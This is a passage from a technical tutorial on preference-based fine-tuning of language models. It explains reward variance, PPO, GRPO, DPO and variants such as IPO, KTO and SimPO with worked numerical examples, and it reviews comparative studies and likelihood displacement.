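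Their assumption of no overlap matters because, in a real network, training on a mediocre response can also make a similar, better one more likely. According to the theory, mediocre responses need not block progress when they resemble better ones. Still, the researchers found the same effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as a requirement to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half a point for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both schemes tended to work well.

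The same pattern appears for individual tokens. If a policy samples a token with probability p and advantage A, *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows that one step changes the token's probability by approximately

Δp ≈ α A p [(1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other tokens]

The change is small when p is close to zero or one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a practical consequence of p being close to one. The researchers wanted models to solve a task if they could and otherwise fall back on a safe response, so they gave full reward for success and partial reward for the fallback. Ordinary policy gradients were highly sensitive to the starting model and the size of the reward. A model that had learned to fall back almost every time received almost no gradient towards success.

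Reinforcing sampled responses may also make the policy's outputs less varied. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that a model's internal features for different texts are often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. As a result, one part of the update from a rewarded token raises that token most in other contexts too. Sampled tokens are usually ones the policy already made likely, so the update makes them even more likely. This argument covers only positive rewards, and subtracting a baseline makes about half the updates lower the sampled token's probability, so it may not be the whole explanation. In Tomihari's experiments, the policy's token distributions became more concentrated during reinforcement learning.

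### Reward variance and the speed of learning

RLHF can make a response more likely only if its reward differs from the average. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread over the responses the policy is likely to write. For the three responses it is 0.61. They prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. By this bound, cutting the variance a thousandfold makes learning at least ten times slower, other things being equal.

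A policy might learn very little from a reward model with 100% accuracy, meaning one that ranks every pair of responses correctly. This would happen if the reward model gave almost the same score to everything the policy normally writes, and its scores differed widely only among responses the policy never produces.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models. A further reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. They also built a reward model that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with the gaps squeezed, and put all the scores on a common scale so that the units would not affect the comparison. Some of the results:

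| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on pairs from other sources | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

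These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but not the largest gain in true reward, because its accuracy was low.

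Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. The best of the four public reward models differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models holds for all language models. Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by ignoring mistakes in which the wrongly favoured response still scores below the policy's average, since these should not matter. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the revised measure usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how well a reward model will train a particular policy.

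### One iteration of PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), published in 2017, became the standard algorithm for RLHF. It extends REINFORCE with a learned baseline for every token and a limit on how much the policy gains from changing in one round. Training uses four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and a value model that supplies the baseline. The settings below come from Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work with open models.

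The policy samples one summary for each of 512 prompts. Over a full run, it samples a million summaries, going through the 116,722 prompts more than eight times.

**Score.** The reward model scores each summary at the token that marks its end. Its outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless because training never used them. A summary with no end token gets a fixed score of −1, which teaches the policy to finish within the length limit.

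The **KL penalty** gives each token a reward of −β log(π(token)/π_ref(token)), and the last token also receives the reward model's score. If β is 0.05 and a token has a probability of 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model, the penalty is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model earns a small bonus. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so these rewards sum to the penalised reward of the whole response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) points out that the objective is the same whether we treat the response as one action or as a series of tokens, provided that later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

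**Estimate advantages.** The value model predicts, at each token, the total reward still to come. When the prediction rises after a token, the token probably helped. The surprise at token t is

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

where r_t is the token's reward and V_t is the prediction before the token. PPO adds up the surprises from token t onwards, shrinking each later one by a further factor λ:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

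For example, a three-token response might have rewards of −0.02, 0.01 and 2.0, with the value model predicting 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2 just before the respective tokens. The surprises are then 0.38, −0.19 and 0.80. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are 0.92, 0.57 and 0.80. With λ = 0, the second token would have an advantage of −0.19, because the value model's prediction fell from 1.4 to 1.2 after it. A low λ gives steadier estimates but relies on the value model being accurate, while λ = 1 uses the actual final reward and gives noisier estimates. Huang and colleagues then subtract the mean of the advantages and divide by their standard deviation.

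The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model and is trained to minimize the squared error of its predictions. Stiennon and colleagues kept its weights separate from the policy's, because sharing them let early updates to the value model damage the policy.

**Take clipped updates.** Generating text is slow, so PPO uses each batch several times, four in this case. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π_new(token)/π_old(token) and maximises

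min(ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is 0.2. At the start ρ equals 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. If a token's advantage is positive and its probability has already risen by more than 20%, the expression is flat and the token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens when the advantage is negative and the probability has fallen by more than 20%. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays active and pulls it back. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so a token can still overshoot when updates for other tokens carry it along.

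The limit is proportional to a token's starting probability, which again favours tokens that are already common. A token at 50% can reach 60% before clipping stops further reinforcement, while a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%.

PPO then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy. PPO works well, but parts of it are based more on practical experience than on theory. Brown and colleagues derived a different algorithm from the exact solution, applied token by token. On summarisation and dialogue with a 1-billion-parameter model, it matched PPO on the RLHF objective and won more comparisons judged by an AI.

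### InstructGPT and the early results

Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model trained this way could beat a much larger one trained by imitation. Labellers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for their RLHF models by about five percentage points, but their 6.7-billion-parameter model was still preferred to the references about 65% of the time.

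In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to a wide range of requests. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and trained it by SFT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. After training the reward model, they ran PPO on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. These prompts needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters, because it saved computation and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model had proved unstable. The final version also mixed some pretraining updates into PPO to preserve other skills.

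Labellers compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of following instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

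These figures measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, since GPT-3 had neither. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model better isolates the effect of the later stages, and InstructGPT won that comparison 73.4 ± 2% of the time. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned its own labellers' tastes. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only what is in the input, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

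### GRPO: a group of samples in place of the value model

PPO's value model is typically as large as the policy, and training the two together roughly doubles GPU memory use, according to *SignalReasoner* (2026). The value model is also hard to train because it must predict the outcome at every token, although the reward model gives a score only at the end. Zeng and colleagues cite an argument that language-model fine-tuning does not need all of PPO's components, because its gradients are less noisy than those PPO was designed for. Their tutorial describes a simpler algorithm, RLOO, which samples several responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others.

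Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses a similar idea. It samples G responses to a prompt and computes each advantage from the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in response i receives this advantage. The clipped update is the same as in PPO. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 1.87, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 15, 25, 35 and 65 would give the same advantages. This normalization suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores are only meaningful relative to other responses to the same prompt.

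Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO reinforce a rare success more strongly. If one of 64 responses is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct response has an advantage of 7.9 and each wrong one has −0.13. If half were correct, the advantages would be 1 and −1. The larger advantage partly makes up for the success's rarity, but only if the policy samples it. If the policy produces a good response 1% of the time, 53% of groups of 64 will not contain one. The division also makes tiny differences in score count as much as large ones, so GRPO can amplify the reward model's noise when the responses are about equally good.

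GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. For each token it adds β times the estimate

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

which is never negative and averages to the KL divergence over tokens sampled from the policy. Its gradient has a less obvious property. If the tokens come from the current policy, then differentiating the estimate gives, on average, the gradient of D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models swapped. GRPO with this penalty thus pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but it does not aim at exactly the exponential solution π*.

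DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question, with β = 0.04 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It made only one update for each batch of samples, so the ratio ρ was always 1 and clipping had no effect. Here GRPO is close to plain REINFORCE with a group baseline. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, higher than any open model of up to 70 billion parameters at the time.

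DeepSeek then used GRPO to train its large general models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and improving benchmark results, especially where there was little SFT data. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1. GRPO also suits tasks with checkable answers, since a program can score a whole group of responses with little compute, and no value model has to predict halfway through a proof whether it will succeed.

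To make this saving, GRPO must generate many responses to each prompt, and it applies each score to a whole response without identifying which parts earned it. If a good answer contains one bad sentence, training reinforces that sentence too. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace much of the instability of RLHF to using one score for a whole response. They warn that dividing the score among individual tokens can amplify its noise, and propose dividing it among sentences first.

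When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the policy gradient. DAPO, a popular variant, therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. It also raises the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability in one round. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025) both follow DAPO in dropping the KL penalty, to let the policy explore more freely. This sets β to zero, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. That is a reasonable aim when a program checks the answer to a maths problem, but it is riskier with a learned reward model, because some of the highest scores will be mistakes.

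## DPO: training directly on pairs of responses

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, but the policy learns directly from the labelled pairs and generates no text during training. The sum Z(x) makes it impractical to compute the exact solution π* from a reward. DPO instead rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy, and Z(x) cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

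### From the exact solution to the loss

The best policy for a reward r is π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The earlier example had β = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. The log-ratios between the best policy and the reference model are then −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z = 1.03 to each recovers the rewards.

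The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π*(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. We now put the policy we are training, π_θ, in place of π*, and fit it to the labels exactly as we would fit a reward model. The quantity r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward, and the margin is m = r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻). The DPO loss for one pair is

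L_DPO = −log σ(m)

Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −80 under the policy and −82 under the reference model, and the rejected one has −75 and −74. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3, the predicted probability that the preferred response wins is 57%, and the loss is 0.554. The policy still gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one. The margin is positive because it depends only on how much each response's log-probability differs from its value under the reference model.

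*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that any reward function can be turned into β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π by adding a unique constant for each prompt, provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't depend on this constant, so DPO can in principle fit any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can, though the two methods may produce different policies in practice.

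The loss takes only a few lines of code. The reference model is frozen and the pairs are fixed, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 6* that this halves peak memory.

### The gradient: two pushes and a weight

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model's terms are constants, so the gradient of the margin contains only the policy's log-probabilities. Together these give

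∇L_DPO = −βσ(−m) [∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x)]

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. The first term in the brackets is the SFT update on the preferred response, which raises its log-probability. The second is the SFT update on the rejected response with its sign reversed, which lowers its log-probability. Both terms are scaled by the same factor, βσ(−m).

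The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and σ(0) = 0.5. With β = 0.1, every pair starts with a weight of 0.05, whether or not the reference model already favours the better response. If training on other pairs moves the policy towards the rejected response and the margin falls to −2, the weight rises to 0.088. The weight is 0.012 at a margin of 2 and 0.002 at a margin of 4. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly.

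The original researchers tested an "unlikelihood" baseline without this weight, which maximises log π(y⁺) and minimises log π(y⁻), with an optional fixed coefficient on the second term. It was usable for generating positive film reviews, but on summarisation it produced strings in which "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to minimising log π(y⁻) without constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss keeps improving as the rejected response becomes less likely. DPO also pushes log π(y⁺) up and log π(y⁻) down, but more weakly as the margin grows.

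### One step with three independent responses

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the model's weights are their logits. The preferred response y⁺ has a probability of 0.2, the rejected response y⁻ has 0.3 and the third has 0.5. The gradient of log π(y) is 1 − π(y) for the logit of y and −π(y′) for the logit of each other response y′. Subtracting the gradient for y⁻ from the gradient for y⁺ cancels the probabilities, leaving +1 for the preferred response's logit, −1 for the rejected one's and 0 for the third.

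A DPO step therefore raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount, δ = αβσ(−m). With β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, a learning rate of 10 gives δ = 0.5. (The rate is so large because we are moving three logits directly, not billions of shared weights.)

| Response | Before | Logit change | Before × exp(change) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.20 | +0.5 | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
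| Other | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.494 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 1.012.

In this setting the preferred response always gains. Write p⁺, p⁻ and q for the three starting probabilities. After the step, the preferred response has probability

p⁺e^δ / (p⁺e^δ + p⁻e^(−δ) + q) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻e^(−2δ) + qe^(−δ))

Since δ is positive, both exponentials on the right are below 1, so the denominator is less than p⁺ + p⁻ + q = 1 and the new probability is greater than p⁺. By the same argument with the signs reversed, the rejected response's probability always falls. Both results hold for any step size and any number of other responses, since q can be their total probability.

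The other response's probability can rise or fall. It rises if p⁻ is greater than p⁺e^δ, because the rejected response then loses more probability than the preferred one gains. With δ = 0.1 instead of 0.5, it rises from 0.500 to 0.504.

The proof requires every response to have its own logit. In a real network, the responses share weights, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred response less likely.

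### How β, the learning rate and the number of steps set the drift

The step in the table multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by e, from 0.67 to 1.81. But the margin in the loss rose only from 0 to 0.1, and the predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. With a small β, the policy must move far from the reference model to produce a moderate margin.

If 75% of labellers prefer y⁺, the best margin is 1.10, the same as for a reward model, so the gap between the two log-ratios is 1.10/β. With β = 0.5, the gap is 2.2, which multiplies the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ by 9. With β = 0.1, it is 11, which multiplies them by about 59,000. Lambert calls DPO's final KL divergence "static" because the dataset and β determine the solution in advance, while RLHF can measure the divergence on new samples and adjust the penalty during training. DPO never computes the KL divergence and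 constrains it only through the log-ratios of the responses in the dataset.

Many DPO runs have no finite solution to reach, because the loss on a pair labeled only once keeps falling as the margin between its two responses grows. The policy therefore keeps drifting until training ends, at a speed that depends on the learning rate.

β also affects this speed. Under plain gradient descent, each step in the example widens the log-ratio gap by 2αβσ(−m), or about αβ at the start. Lowering β therefore slows the early steps, even though it moves the final solution further away. Adam largely removes the first effect, because it cancels the overall scale of the gradient. What remains is how soon the pushes fade. The weight falls to half its starting value when the log-ratio gap reaches 1.10/β, which is 11 for β = 0.1 but 366 for β = 0.003. With a very small β, a short run may end before the weight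 has fallen much, and the learning rate and number of steps then largely determine the drift.

The original default was β = 0.1 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, batches of 64 pairs and an optimiser called RMSprop, which scales gradients much as Adam does. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 150 steps. For summarisation the researchers used β = 0.5. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, later searched for the best settings on six combinations of model and task:

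| Model and task | Best β for DPO | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summarisation | 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general chat | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general chat | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mistral 7B, general chat | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The best β varies more than thirtyfold, so the default of 0.1 can be far from it. The best learning rate varies less, partly because the search covered only 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The chat runs made one pass over 61,135 pairs in batches of 128, or about 480 updates. When the researchers plotted quality against the learning rate divided by β, each method's curve looked similar for the 3B and 8B Llama models. This fits the idea that lowering β and raising the learning rate have partly interchangeable effects.

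### The first experiments

*Direct Preference Optimization* appeared in May 2023 and tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward, which suggests that PPO was optimising the objective poorly.

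The second task was summarising Reddit posts, as in Stiennon and colleagues' work, with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). At high temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as the untuned model's, while DPO's declined much less in quality. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

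The third task was dialogue, with Pythia-2.8B. According to GPT-4, DPO's responses beat the preferred responses in the dataset and were about as good as the best of 128 samples chosen by a reward model. Here the researchers had no working PPO model for comparison. They tried a public one but could not find a prompt or temperature that made it outperform the untuned Pythia model.

These results showed that DPO worked, but they were weaker evidence that it was better than PPO. The comparison depended on how well the researchers had tuned PPO, and GPT-4 was an imperfect judge. It rated "11" as a more helpful answer to "what is 7 plus 2" than a rambling DPO response that contained the right answer. GPT-4 did agree with people about as often as people agreed with one another, at least on summaries.

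According to Lambert, other developers did not find data and settings that worked well until autumn 2023. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then brought DPO into wide use. Several training recipes still included DPO in late 2025: Olmo 3 applied it to reasoning traces, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined it with a loss on individual responses, and Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-normalised version.

### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

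Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss. Most still push the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, but they change the weight on each pair's update or the score that determines that weight.

**IPO** changes when the pushes stop. Let h be the log-ratio gap, which is the margin divided by β. The loss and its gradient are

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))²

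∇L_IPO = −2(1/(2β) − h) [∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x)]

The bracketed terms are the same as in DPO, but the weight falls linearly as the gap h grows, reaching zero at the target h = 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. If the gap overshoots to 7, the weight becomes negative and the step narrows the gap. DPO's weight is always positive, so it never pushes the two responses back together.

The difference comes from the objective. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred, while IPO maximises the probability itself. As a preference approaches certainty, its log-odds grow without limit and overwhelm any KL penalty, but its probability cannot exceed 1. We can calculate the log-ratio gap at which each loss is lowest for β = 0.1:

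| Labellers who prefer y⁺ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The same survey describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that because IPO's target is fixed, it can reach zero loss with the pair still in the wrong order if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target. For example, if the target is 5 and the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 6 higher, the policy still favours that response by 1 at the end. IPO also controls only the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both responses can move far from their reference probabilities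 as long as they move together.

**KTO** removes the pairing. Each response has a label of desirable or undesirable, and the method compares its implicit reward with a baseline z, an estimate of β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Training treats z as a constant. For u = r̂(x, y) − z, the loss on a desirable response is λ_D(1 − σ(u)), and its gradient is

∇L_KTO = −λ_D βσ(u)σ(−u) ∇log π_θ(y | x)

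For an undesirable response, the sign reverses and λ_U replaces λ_D. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes these coefficients as class weights, so developers can use them to compensate when one label is much more common than the other.

With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, the weight starts at its maximum of 0.025 and shrinks as u moves away from zero in either direction, to about 0.010 at both 2 and −2. KTO therefore gives less weight to a desirable response that the policy has already made more likely, as DPO would. It also gives less weight to one that the policy has made much less likely, whereas DPO would give that response the most weight. KTO's weighting limits the harm from wrong labels but risks learning too little from difficult, correctly labeled examples.

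**SimPO** replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model. Its loss is −log σ(s), where

s = (β/|y⁺|) log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π_θ(y⁻ | x) − γ

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. The gradient is

∇L_SimPO = −βσ(−s) [∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻|]

In DPO every token gets the same push, so a long response contributes more to the update in total. *SimPO* (2024) divides each response's log-probability by its length. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 400, each token of the preferred response then gets four times the push of each token of the rejected one. *SimPO* reports that, of its ablations, removing this normalisation hurt results most. Without it, the learned score rose strongly with length, and the model tended to rank pairs wrongly when the preferred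 response was shorter.

The target margin keeps the weight high for longer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) notes that the loss still pushes strongly after the preferred response has become more likely than the rejected one. The weight is still at half its maximum when the gap in average log-probability reaches γ/β, and it fades only beyond that point. The paper argues that this can make a model more confident in a preferred answer whether or not it is true.

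SimPO has no reference model, so from the first step it gives more weight to pairs that the SFT model ranks wrongly. Nothing in its loss pulls the policy back toward the SFT model, either. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SimPO as DPO with a constant in place of the reference probabilities and warns that developers can never train it to convergence and have to rely on a low learning rate and early stopping.

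### What controlled comparisons find

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they differ in models, data and tuning effort. Two larger studies held these conditions more nearly constant. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO but not KTO, and tuned β and the learning rate for each. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own attempts at school maths problems, mostly with shared settings. Some of their results, in percent:

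| Method | Gorbatovski and colleagues: chat, Llama 3.1 8B | Gorbatovski and colleagues: maths, Qwen2.5-14B | Li: maths, 1.5B | Li: maths, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.3 | 24.0 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 32.8 | 49.8 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 32.3 | 52.4 | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 85.8 |
| KTO | – | – | 50.5 | 80.2 |

The chat column shows win rates corrected for length, and the others show accuracy on maths problems. In the first two columns, the choice among DPO, IPO and SimPO matters far less than whether the model has had preference training, and no method comes first in both.

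The settings that worked best help explain why the differences are small. On the 8B chat task, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, which puts IPO's target gap at 500. If the log-ratio gap of a pair grew to 50 during training, DPO's weight would fall by about 7% and IPO's by 10%. At these settings, both losses apply a nearly constant weight to the same two pushes, and Adam cancels most of the difference in scale.

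Gorbatovski and colleagues did find one consistent difference between losses that depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores and losses that have separate terms for the preferred and the rejected response. On the 8B chat task, all four losses of the first kind, which include DPO, IPO and SimPO, had higher win rates (26.8% to 28.2%) than all four of the second (20.8% to 23.2%). The same split appeared with Mistral 7B and in average accuracy on the 14B maths test, but it was weak or absent with smaller models and on easy summarisation.

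Their explanation is that separate terms also reward the model for shifting both scores up or down together, which uses capacity without improving the ranking. They tested this with tiny networks that scored artificial responses. When they added a bias shared by both responses to a prompt, the losses with separate terms did worse at intermediate network sizes, but the difference disappeared in larger networks. Without the bias, all the losses did equally well. KTO also scores responses separately, so it might share this weakness, but the study did not test it. In one set of results from *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), where a reward model supplied the labels, KTO had win rates of 68% to 69% and SimPO had 77% to 80%.

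Li ran DPO and 19 variants five times each on the 1.5B model. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The variants may still differ, because DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and even the best variant's 4.1-point lead was not significant after this correction. The choice of loss made almost no difference outside the training task. On harder competition problems, five training methods, including SFT, scored within 0.54 points of one another.

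SimPO's poor result at 1.5B may be partly due to its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which set a target for the preferred response's average log-probability per token to be 5 higher than the other response's, making its typical token probability 148 times as high. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO results with β between 0.5 and 20 and targets of 0.8 or less. Yet with Li's settings SimPO came first at 7B, partly because its answers followed the required format more reliably. The 7B runs also trained only small added matrices instead of all the weights, but this made little difference in a check at 3B. A ranking of losses on a small model is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on a larger one. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

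## Why training can make the preferred response less likely

The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the margin, the difference between their implicit rewards. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, training raised the preferred response's log-probability from −82 under the reference model to −80 under the policy and lowered the rejected one's from −74 to −75, giving a margin of 0.3. If training had instead lowered the preferred response's to −92 and the rejected one's to −87, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.554. But the preferred response would have become about 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference model, rather than about 7 times as likely.

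Falls like the second are common. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. Since the probabilities of all responses sum to one, other responses gain whatever probability the pair loses. The researchers call displacement benign when the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They also observed displacement with IPO.

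### When both responses fall

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of log π(y⁺ | x) and log π(y⁻ | x). A plain DPO step on one pair moves the weights by C(g⁺ − g⁻), where C = αβσ(−m) is positive. The first-order rule for log-probabilities then gives:

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C(‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

Δ log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C(⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The preferred response loses probability whenever ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is greater than ‖g⁺‖². The margin still grows, because the first change minus the second is C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. It allows three outcomes:

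| Inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Between ‖g⁺‖² and a larger ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Between ‖g⁻‖² and a larger ‖g⁺‖² | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so it cannot exceed both squared lengths. A step therefore never makes the preferred response less likely while making the rejected one more likely.

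Dividing the condition by the lengths of the two gradients shows that the probability of y⁺ falls when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the preferred one, a cosine above 0.5 is enough, but if the rejected gradient is shorter, the probability of y⁺ cannot fall. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which fits the many reports of both responses becoming less likely. They also show a run on Reddit summaries in which both responses became more likely, which is a problem if training is meant to suppress the rejected one.

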